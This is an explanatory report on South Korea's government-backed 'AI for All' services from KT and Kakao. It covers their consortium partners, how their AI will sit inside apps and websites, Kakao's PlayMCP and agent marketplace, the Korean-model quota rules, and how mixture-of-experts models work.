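KT plans to put its AI inside websites and apps that people already visit. Someone comparing air conditioners on a shopping site, or looking for a flat on a property site, would press a button and ask the AI there. KT will also offer a separate app and website, provisionally named Ieum Cube (이음큐브); *ieum* means a joint or link. By 26 November, KT had applied for the trademark but had not settled on the name, according to 최 and 윤 (2026), in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*.

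After KT's briefing on 11 September, 이 (2026) reported in *앱 설치 없이 포털·쇼핑서 바로 쓴다"…KT, 대국민 AI '이음' 승부수* that the company doubts search and conversation alone would win over people who are used to ChatGPT. Public agents may not set KT apart either, because all three operators depend on the same government APIs. KT is therefore relying on everyday services and an AI that remembers its users.

### The members

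The consortium consists of KT and 16 partners. Telecompaper's *KT consortium plans December launch for integrated AI service* names all 17 in its account of their 12 October meeting in Seoul. Some earlier lists are shorter. 서 named 15 partners on the day bidding closed, leaving out NC AI, which KT included in its announcement the next morning.

| Field | Members | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | KT | Network, cloud, overall operation and the Token Factory, which routes requests to suitable models |
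| Search | Daum | Web portal with search, mail, financial pages and online communities; user accounts |
| Shopping | Musinsa, ConnectWave | Fashion (Musinsa); the price-comparison site Danawa (ConnectWave) |
| Property | Zigbang | Listings and apartment prices |
| Finance | BC Card, DeepSearch | Card and financial services |
| Education | EBS, Mathpresso | Educational broadcasting (EBS); study services (Mathpresso) |
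| Public services | Saltlux | Links to public data, and an AI model for public services |
| AI models and platforms | Upstage, Motif Technologies, NC AI, ActionPower | Language models, 3D and sound generation, other AI technology |
| Infrastructure | Rebellions, Lablup, VESSL AI | AI chips (Rebellions); software for managing computing resources and running AI |

Upstage's Solar is the main model, and KT's own Mi:dm is one of four others. KT has explained in some detail how the models divide the work, but has been less specific about several of the everyday services. Most of its examples involve Danawa, Zigbang or Daum. For BC Card, EBS and Mathpresso, coverage mostly mentions only a field, such as finance or education, and not what a user could do.

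Lee Jin-hyung, a KT division head, said in September that five to seven more companies had asked to join, including some in finance and in hotel and restaurant booking. He thought they would be too late for the December launch and expected to start adding them in February or March (서, 2026, *KT "'모두의 AI'로 검색·쇼핑·공공 연결…국산 AI 5종 최적 활용*).

### How Ieum Inside works

KT calls its approach Ieum Inside. A participating company adds a software development kit, a package of ready-made code, to its website or app. The kit adds a round "bubble button" that users can press to open the AI without switching apps. Companies outside the consortium can also apply for the kit.

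Users can also start in Ieum Cube and ask for apartments that suit their budget and commute. The AI finds suitable areas and apartment complexes and shows recent sale prices, market values and nearby amenities, according to *말 한마디면 알아서 척척"…KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출격* (박, 2026). Other AI agents mostly bring outside services into their own platform in this way. KT says its approach differs because it also sends its AI out to those services.

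Many AI companies connect their models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. KT wants a deeper connection, which it calls "Open MCP", that would give its AI access to partners' databases. With Danawa's database, for example, the AI could check current products and prices rather than rely on an old web page.

SK Telecom's plan to telephone restaurants requires no technical work from them, whereas KT's partners have to install code and open up their data. This gives KT's AI exact prices and product details, so KT's method should be more reliable, but it will work only with companies that join.

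Users will sign in to Ieum Cube with a Daum account, but partners such as Musinsa have their own logins, so someone who moves from a recommendation to a purchase may have to sign in again. KT plans to introduce a single login in the first half of 2027 using OAuth, a standard that lets people use one account to sign in to other services.

### The 60 million figure

KT says its consortium's services have more than 60 million points of contact with users. 박 (2026) reported in *KT, 6000만 생활 접점에 '모두의 AI' 심는다* that KT was already using the figure on 27 August, the day of the bidders' presentations. The scoring rewarded a plan for attracting users, so KT had good reason to choose a large number.

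South Korea has about 52 million people, so even if all of them used at least one of the consortium's services, some 8 million of the 60 million contacts would be repeats. The real overlap must be much larger, because a person who searches on Daum, buys shoes from Musinsa and checks flat prices on Zigbang probably counts three times. 함 (2026), in *앱 따로 안 켜도 AI 사용 가능... KT, 다음·무신사·직방에 ‘모두의 AI’ 심는다*, nevertheless described the contacts as 60 million "users".

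It is also unclear what KT counts as a contact. Lee mentioned 48 million existing accounts, apparently Daum's, and KT has about 9 million set-top boxes for Genie TV, its internet television service. Together these come to 57 million, which would leave only about 3 million for Musinsa, Zigbang, Danawa, BC Card and EBS combined. That is hard to believe. KT may have left some services out, or it may have counted active users for some and accounts for others.

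KT's targets are a better guide to how many people might use the service than the number of contacts it advertises. Its initial goal of up to 5 million monthly users is about a twelfth of that number. KT also planned to build capacity for up to 20 million in 2027, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] '모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은*, though this is not a forecast of use.

The contacts still have some value, because the maker of a new app has to persuade people to install it, whereas KT can show its button to people who came to do something else. But many of them will ignore the button, especially if they already know how to use the site.

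### Choosing an air conditioner on Danawa

KT's most detailed shopping example is a search for a window air conditioner. KT described this example at the September briefing and showed sample screens at a seminar on 14 October.

The user searches for window air conditioners on Danawa and presses the Ieum button. The AI asks for details missing from the search, such as where the unit will go, and the user types in what they need. The AI then picks suitable products and compares their prices, power consumption and main features. 김 explains that people who get a recommendation from an ordinary chatbot must then go to a shop to check the real price and terms of sale. KT wants to put the advice and the products on the same page.

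The follow-up question could matter a great deal, because the AI cannot work out which unit is the better buy without knowing how the person will use it. Suppose, with invented prices, that one unit costs 400,000 won and another costs 480,000 won but uses 150 watts less. Someone who runs the more expensive unit for eight hours a day over a 60-day summer would save 72 kilowatt-hours. At 200 won per kilowatt-hour, that is 14,400 won a year, which would recover the extra 80,000 won in between five and six summers. Someone who runs it for two hours a day would need about 22 summers.

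The user still has to measure the window, because the AI can only work with the size they give it. They also have to decide whether a quieter unit is worth more money and check the seller's delivery and installation terms. KT says the AI will take people through to a purchase, but it plans to introduce bookings and payments in stages. In the first version, the user will probably choose the unit and pay for it on the seller's site, much as they do now.

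This makes the example more modest than KT's talk of an AI that acts, but perhaps more useful at launch, because a mistaken order costs money, while a poor comparison wastes only a few minutes and can be checked against the product page.

### What KT plans for December

The early versions concentrate on answering questions. According to 유 (2026), in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*, KT's closed beta began on 16 October, and its first users included staff of the consortium's companies and of public bodies. It covered the weather, everyday information, shares, public figures and entertainment. Someone who asked about a television drama would get the plot, the cast, the actors' other work and the book or comic it was based on. For property questions, the AI used Zigbang's data on apartment complexes and prices. It also explained government support schemes and sent users to the relevant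 official page.

KT planned to add users and tasks in November, open the service to everyone in December, and then gradually add functions that do more than answer questions. At the October meeting, Daum's chief executive, Lee Geon-su, said the members had worked under severe time pressure but got the beta into good shape, according to *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도* (안, 2026).

One of the two more ambitious features planned for December is memory. The AI would remember a user's conversations, interests and habits, and use them to offer information before the user asks. In KT's video, the AI warns a self-employed delivery driver that a vehicle inspection is coming due, finds a nearby centre, helps with the booking and puts the date in a calendar. On Zigbang, it could tell users about a new sale price or listing in an apartment complex they have been watching.

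KT says the reminders draw on earlier conversations and stored information about the user. If the AI has the wrong vehicle inspection date, a driver who relies on it could be worse off than one who wrote the date down. Ideally, the date would come from an official vehicle record.

The other feature generates images and 3D models using NC AI's technology. In KT's example, a user creates a 3D character, and the service links it to related merchandise. At an AI exhibition in Seoul in October, visitors could design a character and have it 3D-printed. This is probably good publicity, though it has little to do with the everyday problems that KT says it wants to solve.

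| Feature | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Ieum Cube app and website | 15 December 2026 |
| Remembered preferences and reminders | December 2026 |
| 3D generation | December 2026 |
| AI inside Danawa, Musinsa and Zigbang | In development in October; no firm date |
| AI on Genie TV | No separate date |
| Further partner companies | From February or March 2027 |
| Single login for partner services | First half of 2027 |
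| AI agent for office work and programming on a PC | First half of 2027 |

The December dates for memory and 3D generation were given in October, before reports in late November that specialised agents would follow in 2027. That delay need not affect memory, since a chatbot can remember a user's preferences without a specialised agent, but the help with booking an inspection shown in the video looks less certain.

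### Television

KT intends to bring Ieum Inside to Genie TV so that people can use the same AI on television as in the app or on the website. 김 reported that on 2 December the ministry still named television as one of KT's main channels. KT has about 9 million Genie TV boxes, according to *KT, 900만 셋톱박스 데이터로 TV광고 최적화...도달률 2배* (박, 2026).

Some Genie TV customers already have an AI agent that is not part of AI for All. 홍 (2026) reported in *KT, '지니TV 셋톱박스 A2' 출시..."AI로 검색하고 화질 개선* that the agent comes with the A2, a set-top box KT launched on 9 September, and can find a programme from a description of its content. KT will have to make the difference between the two services clear, or viewers may not realise that AI for All is new.

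Television could help people who rarely use a smartphone or computer. A large screen also suits comparisons better than a phone call, since viewers can see several air conditioners side by side. But typing with a remote control is slow, so the service would need good speech recognition to be very useful.

Memory is a harder problem on a television because a household usually shares it. If the AI remembers one person's search for a flat or question about an illness, it could show a related reminder to everyone in the room. Separate profiles would help if people remember to switch between them. It would be simpler to turn off personal reminders on the television by default.

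### When a shop supplies the recommendation

Under Ieum Inside, Danawa, Musinsa and Zigbang display the button and supply the data the AI uses to make recommendations. All three have a commercial interest in what the user does next. Danawa sends shoppers to sellers, Musinsa sells clothes and Zigbang carries estate agents' listings.

The data the AI searches can bias its advice even if nobody interferes with the AI. If a user asks for a warm coat on Musinsa and the AI searches only Musinsa's database, it cannot recommend a cheaper one from another shop. This is less of a concern with Danawa, which compares many sellers. Zigbang's alerts are harder to judge. An alert about a flat in a complex the user is watching may be what they wanted, but it would also be an advertisement if an agent could pay to have it sent.

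Shops already decide which products to show first, but a place on an AI's list is worth more to a seller because the AI recommends three or four products, while a results page may show dozens. Most customers understand that a shop wants to sell them something, but they may assume that advice from a government-backed service is neutral. In the air-conditioner example, the order could depend on how many hours of use the AI assumes, and a buyer could not easily tell whether a commercial interest had influenced that assumption. KT could fairly argue that an AI with current prices, answering a customer's own questions, is still an improvement on an ordinary results page.

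Neither KT nor the ministry appears to have published a rule on how the AI should rank products or whether it must label paid recommendations. The tender allowed operators to run advertising. At its September briefing, KT discussed earning money from credits, tokens and paid agents for professional work, and 이's account mentions no plan to sell places in recommendations. KT has an advertising business and uses viewing data from its set-top boxes to help television advertisements reach more people. Nothing suggests that KT intends to use Ieum Cube conversations in the same way, but a published rule against doing so would be more reassuring.

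KT's agreements with its partners may deal with some of this, but in October they were still discussing who would have authority over the user's final action, such as a booking, according to 안. Once the service opens, outsiders could check by asking for the same air conditioner in Ieum Cube and on Danawa. If the results appear in a different order, KT should be able to explain why. The difference would not prove that anyone had paid for a better place, since the AI may have different information on each page.

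## The Kakao consortium and its KakaoTalk service

Kakao is putting its service, Toktok Baksa (톡톡박사), inside KakaoTalk, an app that nearly everyone in the country already has. People will ask questions and apply for things by chatting with a character named Boksimi (복심이), according to 김's report of 2 December. Kakao is also building a platform behind the messenger where other companies can offer their own AI agents, which is more ambitious and will take longer.

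### The members

The consortium has 15 members, Kakao and 14 partners. The roles in the table come mainly from the consortium's announcement, as reported by 박 (2026) in *카카오, IT·의료·금융 등 14개사와 '모두의 AI' 사업 출사표*.

| Field | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Kakao | Planning, development and operation; access through KakaoTalk |
| AI models | LG AI Research | Supplying and improving its model; safety checks |
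| Telephone | LG Uplus | Telephone access; testing quality under heavy use |
| Appliances | LG Electronics | Links to devices in the home |
| Public systems | LG CNS | Links to public data and systems |
| Infrastructure | Kakao Enterprise, FuriosaAI | Cloud platform (Kakao Enterprise); Korean AI chips (FuriosaAI) |
| Health | Seoul National University Hospital, Lunit | Checking the quality and suitability of health models |
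| Care for older people | Wonderful Platform | Checking that older people can use the care service safely |
| Finance, tax and jobs | Shinhan Bank, Jobis & Villains, Worxphere | Everyday services in these fields |
| AI education | Day1Company | Teaching people to use AI |
| Data | Crowdworks | Data quality |

LG Uplus does more than provide telephone access. Ko Jin-tae, an executive there, said in a joint interview with Kakao's Kim Se-woong in September that Kakao was very strong in apps, while LG Uplus would run the AI models and the processors together (정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스*). The service will combine Kakao's Kanana models with LG's EXAONE models. LG Electronics has the vaguest of the four LG roles, since the announcement mentions devices in living spaces but names no appliance or task.

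Several members of Kakao's consortium are there to check the service rather than to bring customers to it. In health, for example, Kakao has a leading hospital and a medical AI company to review its models. Their review may make Kakao's health advice more reliable, but it does not provide appointment booking, which SK Telecom gets from its partner Goodoc.

Kakao needs partners with large audiences much less than KT does. The members of its consortium also have fewer ready-made services, which helps explain why Kakao wants outside developers to supply so many of the agents.

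### How a user opens the service

In October, Kakao described two ways to open the service, through the friends tab and through the chat list. From the chat list, users would select a channel labelled 모두의 AI, which opens the service's own screen. The final layout may differ, because Kim said the service would appear on KakaoTalk's main screens after the trial.

At Kakao's developer conference on 14 October, Yu Yong-ha, who leads product development for the service, said it will next show new users sample questions on subjects such as welfare benefits and festivals. These should help people who don't know what to ask an AI. A user could type "tell me which benefits suit me", add their location and circumstances, and get guidance based on those details, according to 정 (2026), in *카톡서 "나한테 맞는 복지 혜택 알려줘"⋯카카오 '모두의 AI'로 생활 속 질문 '척척'*.

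The screen is a web page that opens from KakaoTalk, so it can also work on a PC or inside another company's service. Kakao has separated the screen from the agent platform, the system that interprets a request and carries it out. A bank, for instance, could connect its own screen to the platform without rebuilding the agents.

Kim said Kakao first chose this design mainly because it made the service easy to attach to KakaoTalk. His broader aim, as 김 reported, was for the front end to be KakaoTalk or even Government24. He mentioned Government24 as an example of what the design allows and did not announce an agreement with the government. If the government did adopt the design, people could use the agents on Kakao's platform without a KakaoTalk account.

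### How PlayMCP works

To find out which festivals are on this weekend, an AI model needs a connection to a system that holds the information. Without a common standard, each AI company would have to write separate code for each outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which KT also uses, provides a shared format, so a developer can build a connection once and offer it to any AI application that supports the standard.

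PlayMCP is Kakao's platform for these connections. Suppose a small company has a database of local festivals and wants AI services to use it.

1. The company writes an MCP server, a program that sits between its database and the AI. The server provides a list of tools, in this case a festival search, with a description of what each tool does and what information it needs, such as a region and a date.
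2. The company registers the server on PlayMCP and tests it with an AI model. It needs to find out whether the model chooses the tool at the right moment and fills in the right region and date. If the description is vague, the model may ignore a tool that works perfectly well.
3. The company makes the server public, and AI services that connect to it can read the list of tools.
4. A user asks what is on near Jeonju on Saturday. The model picks the festival search and sends the region and date to the server.
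5. The server searches the database and returns the results, and the model writes the answer.

The festival search is a tool rather than an agent because it does one job when a model calls it. An agent planning a weekend away might call the festival search, then a train timetable, then a hotel search, and decide what to do if the hotels are full.

PlayMCP had 468 public servers on 16 September, about 31 times as many as when it started a little over a year earlier, according to 변 (2026), in *카카오 '플레이MCP' 서버 1년 새 31배 늘었다…에이전트 생태계 확장*. That implies it started with only about 15, so the growth rate is less impressive than it sounds. The total shows that developers are interested, but not how many people use the servers, and some may be experiments that nobody maintains. More encouragingly, Kakao has begun to use PlayMCP in services inside KakaoTalk.

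### The agent marketplace

The marketplace, which opened on 4 December, is meant to work like an app store for agents. Kakao and Kakao Enterprise built it under a separate government project, which the ministry runs with the National Information Society Agency. The project runs until December 2027 and has a budget of about 11 billion won, funded by the state and the companies, according to 박 (2026) in *카카오, 과기정통부 'AI 에이전트 마켓플레이스 개발 사업' 선정*.

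Developers can create and test an agent with a tool named AI Builder. They then submit it for a review that includes security checks, and release it if it passes. Users describe what they need in ordinary language, and the marketplace recommends suitable agents, which they can try before choosing one. In one example, a user asks for an agent that can organise a meeting transcript and do the follow-up work.

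One of the first agents plans trips. The ministry developed it with Nol Universe, a travel company, and released it on the same day. According to 최's report of 4 December, it suggests an itinerary, compares flights, accommodation and tours, and takes the user to a page to book and pay. The user still has to complete the purchase. In total, the travel project is due to add four agents to the marketplace, along with eight MCP tools for services such as flights and hotels.

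Kakao intends to link PlayMCP to the marketplace, so that a developer who has tested something on one can offer it on the other. It also wants Toktok Baksa to use agents from outside companies. When the consortia presented their plans on 4 September, Kakao listed the open marketplace among its later expansions, according to mt.co.kr's *Just by speaking, you can apply and pay*. Toktok Baksa may therefore offer few or none of the marketplace's agents on 15 December, even though the marketplace is already running.

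Kakao's marketplace may also conflict with AI for All's 20 percent limit on the use of foreign models, because Kakao designed it to work with both Korean and foreign models. If Toktok Baksa's users came to rely on outside agents that run on foreign models, the ministry would have to decide whether that use counts towards the limit. Counting it would restrict which agents Kakao could offer, but the limit would be weaker if the ministry excluded that use.

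Kakao also wants to let users create agents by describing them, starting in 2027. Someone might ask for an agent that helps book health check-ups, then decide what it should do, in what order, and when it must ask for approval. If this works, people could get an agent for a very particular need without waiting for a developer to decide there is a market for it.

### The start-up alliance

Kakao has an alliance for start-ups that could not join the consortium under the tender rules. It is also open to companies that came along after the bid. By mid-October the alliance had 19 members, which brought the whole group to 34 companies and institutions. Yu said that the number was growing and that Kakao wanted to set common standards for working together.

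The figure of 34 is comparable with SK Telecom's wider total of 31, but not with KT's 17, which counts only formal members.

A start-up can offer a tool without joining the alliance, by registering a server on PlayMCP or submitting an agent to the marketplace. Joining presumably brings closer involvement in Toktok Baksa itself, including a chance to influence how outside services fit into it. A place in the main service could be worth far more to a young company than a listing among hundreds of others. But Kakao would decide who gets a place, and it also develops its own agents, so published standards for choosing partners would help start-ups more than a longer list of members.

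### The telephone service

Kakao and LG Uplus want to make the AI available by telephone as well as through KakaoTalk. On the day the ministry chose the operators, Financial News reported that the two companies would launch a light version of a general-purpose telephone service this year and add functions gradually. They have said little about what "light" means, but the service could answer spoken questions at first and leave applications and payments for later.

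Kim gave an example of the help he eventually wants to provide. If an older person qualified for a public benefit, the AI would explain the benefit, apply for it and follow the case until the person received the money, rather than just send a notice. If the process took several days, it would send updates by text or through KakaoTalk's notification service.

Telephone access would help people who do not use KakaoTalk, as well as older users who would rather not type questions to an AI. However, SK Telecom has centred its own service on the telephone and has described its plans in much more detail. When the ministry announced the launch date on 2 December, it described Toktok Baksa as a KakaoTalk service and did not mention calls, so the telephone version may not be ready on 15 December.

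### Having KakaoTalk and choosing its AI

KakaoTalk has about 48 million users according to 서, and 49 million according to 박 (2026), in *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*. Either figure is more than 90 percent of the population. Both are for a single app, unlike KT's 60 million points of contact.

Kakao is in the best position to offer its service because people open a messenger many times a day, and it can put its AI a tap or two away without persuading anyone to install an app. But nearly all KakaoTalk users can also telephone SK Telecom's AI or visit one of KT's partner sites.

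Kakao wants the service to reach 5 million monthly users by the end of the year, about a tenth of KakaoTalk's total, and 10 million in 2027. Kim said the company had looked at how quickly KakaoPay, its payment service, grew when it started inside KakaoTalk, and concluded that 5 million was achievable. He admitted that the number was partly an aspiration.

KakaoPay shows that a new service can spread quickly inside the messenger, but it is an imperfect comparison. Sending money to a friend fits naturally into a chat and gives the friend a reason to sign up too, whereas asking an AI about welfare benefits does not recruit anyone else.

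Toktok Baksa will also have competition inside KakaoTalk, much of it from Kakao.

| AI service in KakaoTalk | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Kakao | Answers questions and connects to outside services | Available |
| Kanana in KakaoTalk | Follows a conversation and offers help without being asked | Available |
| AI 국민비서 ("AI public assistant") | Helps with public services | Trial with the interior ministry |
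| Kanana Space | Voice assistant that opens with a two-finger swipe | Closed test with selected users from December |
| Toktok Baksa | General chatbot, with agents to follow | Launch on 15 December |

ChatGPT is probably the most serious rival on this list. By July, the version in KakaoTalk already connected to 21 outside services, including Musinsa and Zigbang, according to *카카오톡, 외부 연동 확장…'에이전트 AI 플랫폼' 전환 속도* (변, 2026). Both companies belong to KT's consortium. A KakaoTalk user could therefore reach two of KT's main partners through an American company's AI months before either Korean service was due to open.

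정 (2026), in *카카오 "AI로 다음 10년도 연결"⋯'말하면 척척' 카톡 AI 비서 12월 시범 운영*, reported that Kakao's chief executive, Chung Shin-a, cited a survey in October in which about 20 percent of people used AI for ordinary chat and fewer than 1 percent used it extensively. She did not name the survey, and its figures are much lower than the 44.5 percent of regular users in the government's bidding documents. If she is right, Kakao still has many people to win over. They can already open ChatGPT from KakaoTalk, so easy access alone has not been enough to interest them. Toktok Baksa will need to do something they want and cannot already get, and help with public benefits is the most promising candidate.

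Kakao's commercial plans may conflict with promoting Toktok Baksa. It wants AI revenue to reach about 1 trillion won in 2030, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 카톡에 말하면 라이언 AI가 대답⋯12월 제한적으로 시범 운영*. Kakao decides which AI gets the most prominent place in KakaoTalk, and it could earn more by giving that place to Kanana Space than to a free service under a government brand. Nothing suggests that it intends to neglect Toktok Baksa, and the promise of a place on the main screens suggests that it doesn't. But its incentive to favor Kanana Space will probably grow if state support shrinks as planned.

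Foreign competition may also arrive in the same month. *메타 뮤즈, 이달 韓 상륙 …국내 AI 에이전트 시장 지각변동 예고* (변, 2026) reports that Meta has been preparing links with some Korean platforms and could launch its agent, Muse, in Korea in December, although technical problems might delay the launch.

Kakao could easily meet its target for monthly users without achieving much, because a person who opens Toktok Baksa once out of curiosity counts. If a tenth of KakaoTalk's 49 million users tried it in December, Kakao would nearly reach its goal. If only one in five of them came back in January, the service would have fewer than a million users, and Kim thinks a Korean mobile service struggles to grow below that level. Kakao said it would use the October trial to see whether people returned after their first visit, but it does not appear to have published the result.

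## The Korean models each consortium uses

By 28 August, when the ministry announced the winners, each consortium had listed several Korean models and no foreign ones. How many people return to the three services after a first try will depend partly on the quality of these models' answers.

| Operator | Main model (developer) | Other models (developer) |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | Solar Open 2 (Upstage), Motif 3 (Motif Technologies), K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG AI Research) |
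| KT | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 (KT) or Solar Pro 4 (Upstage); accounts differ | Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) |
| Kakao | No single main model named | Kanana (Kakao), EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG AI Research) |

The lists come from Nam and from Han's (2026) *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation Emerge as Final Winners of “AI for Everyone”*. The English version of Han's article calls KT's model "Belief K Pro 2.5", a literal translation of the Korean name.

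Nam reported that KT would mainly use its own Mi:dm, but KT puts Upstage's Solar first in its description of how five models will divide the work. KT may have changed its plan after the selection. The choice of main model affects how easily KT can meet the ministry's quotas.

### The rule on Korean models

The ministry requires at least 50 percent of a service's model use to come from Korean models that meet the foundation model project's standard of independence. At least 30 percent must come from Korean companies other than the operator. Foreign models may make up at most 20 percent, and only for work that Korean models cannot do.

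The 50 and 30 percent minimums can overlap. Lee Jong-geun, the ministry official who explained the tender in July, said an operator without its own model could use another company's qualifying model for at least half its service. It would then meet the 30 percent minimum automatically, as 안 reported. It would still need Korean models for at least 80 percent of the total, the minimum 박 found in the tender guide.

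SK Telecom has a strong model of its own, A.X K2, but can use it for at most 70 percent of A.Dot All because other Korean companies must supply at least 30 percent. If SK Telecom also used foreign models up to their limit, the maximum share for A.X K2 would be 50 percent.

The standard of independence includes training from scratch, which means starting with an untrained model instead of adapting one that another company has trained. For companies that had dropped out of the foundation model project, Lee seemed to let each company make the first judgement on this, and the company benefits from a favourable answer.

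That judgement could matter to KT and Kakao, which, according to 박, both failed at the presentation stage of the foundation model project. If Mi:dm qualifies, KT can build its service around it and use Solar and Motif 3 for the 30 percent. Otherwise, other models have to supply at least half. KT could meet both minimums by building around Solar instead, if Solar Pro 4 meets the standard. Kakao could do the same with LG's models if Kanana did not qualify.

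### What counts as half

In July the ministry was considering output tokens, the tokens a model writes rather than reads, as the unit for measuring model use. This would make the percentage limit on foreign models much stricter than it looks.

Suppose a service receives 100 requests. Korean models answer the 95 easy ones in 200 tokens each, or 19,000 tokens. A foreign model handles the five hardest and writes 4,000 tokens for each, most of them intermediate reasoning that the user never sees. The foreign model then handles 5 percent of the requests but writes 20,000 of the 39,000 tokens, or 51 percent. To stay within 20 percent of the total, it could write only 4,750 tokens, enough for one of the five requests.

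The ministry permits foreign models for two uses, difficult reasoning and multimodal work, which involves images or sound as well as text. An operator that used a foreign model for reasoning could reach the limit after very few requests, unless the ministry excluded intermediate reasoning from the count.

Counting output tokens would also leave a loophole. A foreign model could read a hundred-page contract and return a one-line finding, which a Korean model would then expand into a full reply. The Korean model would produce nearly all the output, even though the foreign model did the difficult part.

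Models also divide text into tokens differently. If a foreign model splits a Korean sentence into 30 tokens and a Korean model splits it into 20, the foreign model uses up its allowance 50% faster for the same sentence. The ministry could avoid this by counting characters in the replies instead, but that would leave out the intermediate reasoning.

A ministry official told 김 that the ratios were a policy standard rather than a precise technical measure. The government chose 50 percent because it thought a service needed at least that share of independent models to count as independent. AI companies complained that the counting method was unclear and that the ministry had no way to keep checking the ratios after launch.

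Counting should be fairly easy once the ministry has decided what unit to count, since an operator's system has to record which model it used for each request. Verifying the total is harder. The ministry could ask for monthly figures and compare them with a random sample of the records, which would not require access to the models.

An anonymous AI company employee objected to allowing any foreign models, arguing that the state was spending taxpayers' money to strengthen Korean AI while the operators would be paying foreign companies for their models. The government replied that it would not cover those fees. This only partly answers the objection, because state support for other costs leaves an operator with more of its own money to spend on foreign models. But paying the fees themselves gives operators a reason to keep foreign use low even if nobody checks the quota.

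### Rivals with the same suppliers

SK Telecom uses four models, one each from SK Telecom itself, Upstage, Motif Technologies and LG AI Research. These four teams were still competing in the foundation model project in July. SK Telecom should therefore have little trouble meeting the 50 percent minimum, but its choice also makes it the operator most dependent on its rivals' partners.

| Developer | Consortium it belongs to | Models SK Telecom uses | Models KT uses | Models Kakao uses |
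|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | SK Telecom | A.X K2 | None named | None named |
| Upstage | KT | Solar Open 2 | Solar Pro 4 | None named |
| Motif Technologies | KT | Motif 3 | Motif 3 | None named |
| LG AI Research | Kakao | K-EXAONE 2.0 | None named | EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| KT | KT | None named | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | None named |
| Kakao | Kakao | None named | None named | Kanana |

All three outside models that SK Telecom named come from members of competing consortia. If SK Telecom meets the 30 percent minimum with these models alone, members of rival consortia will supply at least that share of A.Dot All's model use. KT and Kakao avoid this because they listed only models from members of their own consortia.

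Rebellions, the AI chip maker in KT's consortium, was previously a member of SK Telecom's group in the foundation model project. SK Telecom (2025) said Rebellions' chips made an earlier model, A.X K1, more efficient.

How much SK Telecom depends on these developers will vary with how it gets their models. Lee said operators could use another company's model through an API, download an open-source one, or negotiate the right to use one. If it used an API, A.Dot All would send users' requests to a company that also works for KT or Kakao. That company could read them unless the contract and the technical design prevented it, and it could later raise its price. With a downloaded model, SK Telecom could keep the requests on its own machines and would need the developer only for new versions.

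A fault in a shared model can affect every service that uses it. If Motif 3 gives dangerous advice about a medicine, the same mistake could appear in A.Dot All and Ieum Cube. A fault in K-EXAONE 2.0 could affect A.Dot All and Toktok Baksa. No listed model serves all three operators, so a user who doubted an answer could usually check it against a different model by asking another service.

The ministry introduced the 30 percent minimum to spread the work among more Korean AI companies. The rule has partly succeeded, since Upstage, Motif and LG AI Research each stand to gain users from more than one source or more than one model. However, the rule still allows Kakao to meet the minimum with one supplier, LG AI Research, which is also one of its partners.

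### Why a large model uses only part of itself

A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, according to Nam. Parameters are the numbers a developer adjusts during training, and they determine what text the model produces from its input. A "dense" model uses nearly all of its parameters to process each token. Running a dense model of this size would be very expensive for a free national service.

Developers can avoid much of the cost with a design known as a mixture of experts. It replaces some of the large blocks inside a model with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router gives every expert a score and selects the few with the highest scores. Only those experts process the token, and the model adds their results together, giving more weight to those with higher scores. In symbols, if *x* is the token's internal representation, the output is

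*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₖ*E*ₖ(*x*),

where *E*₁ to *E*ₖ are the selected experts and *g*₁ to *g*ₖ are their weights. The next token may go to different experts. The name is a little misleading, because an expert rarely corresponds to a subject such as tax or medicine. The router and the experts develop their division of labour during training, and it often follows patterns that people would find hard to name.

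SK Telecom announced A.X K1, the predecessor of A.X K2, on 28 December 2025 and has given both its total and active parameter counts. The label "519B-A33B" means that the model has 519 billion parameters and activates 33 billion of them, or about 6.4 percent, for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so A.X K1 needs about 66 billion operations. A dense model of the same size would need more than a trillion, nearly 16 times as many.

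If A.X K2 activated the same proportion of its parameters, it would use about 44 billion for each token. The actual figure may differ, because a developer can add experts without activating more of them at a time. This increases the total number of parameters but barely changes the computation for each token.

The unused parameters still take up memory, because the router might send the next token to any expert. At one byte per parameter, A.X K2's parameters alone would fill 688 gigabytes, most of the memory of four B200 processors. The design therefore suits services with many users, whose tokens can use different experts at the same time, so less of that memory sits idle.

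A model's total parameter count is a weak guide to the quality of its answers. Larger models often perform better, but the quality of the data and training can outweigh a difference in size. A.X K2, for example, has about a third more parameters than A.X K1 but is not necessarily a third better. SK Telecom argued in its announcement that models with more than 500 billion parameters are more reliable at complex mathematics and at working in several languages, citing "global cases" but no test scores for A.X K1.

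SK Telecom also described A.X K1 as a "teacher model" for models with fewer than about 70 billion parameters. A teacher model produces answers that a smaller model learns to imitate, a method usually called distillation. The smaller model is usually less capable, but it can answer routine questions at a much lower cost. SK Telecom was already planning to offer A.X K1 by phone call, text message, website and app, the same four routes it now intends for A.Dot All. Smaller models of this kind would suit a service that answers millions of short phone questions.

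SK Telecom also said it would release A.X K1 as open source and publish part of the model's training data. Outsiders could then test the model without the company's permission, and other Korean companies could build on it. If SK Telecom does the same with A.X K2, researchers could test the main model behind A.Dot All even while the service remained closed to them.

### How Token Factory chooses a model

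KT is building Token Factory to decide which of its Korean models should answer each request. *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year* (Han, 2026) describes it as a platform that runs the models on both GPUs, such as Nvidia's B200, and NPUs, chips designed specifically for AI work.

Token Factory chooses among whole models. It might pick Solar for a question, for example, and if Solar is a mixture of experts, a router inside Solar would then choose which parts of the model, called experts, to use for each token of the reply.

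If someone asks whether it will rain in Daejeon tomorrow morning, a small model can request a forecast from a weather service and answer in a sentence of perhaps 40 tokens. A much larger model would write nearly the same sentence at a higher cost, so Token Factory should choose the small one.

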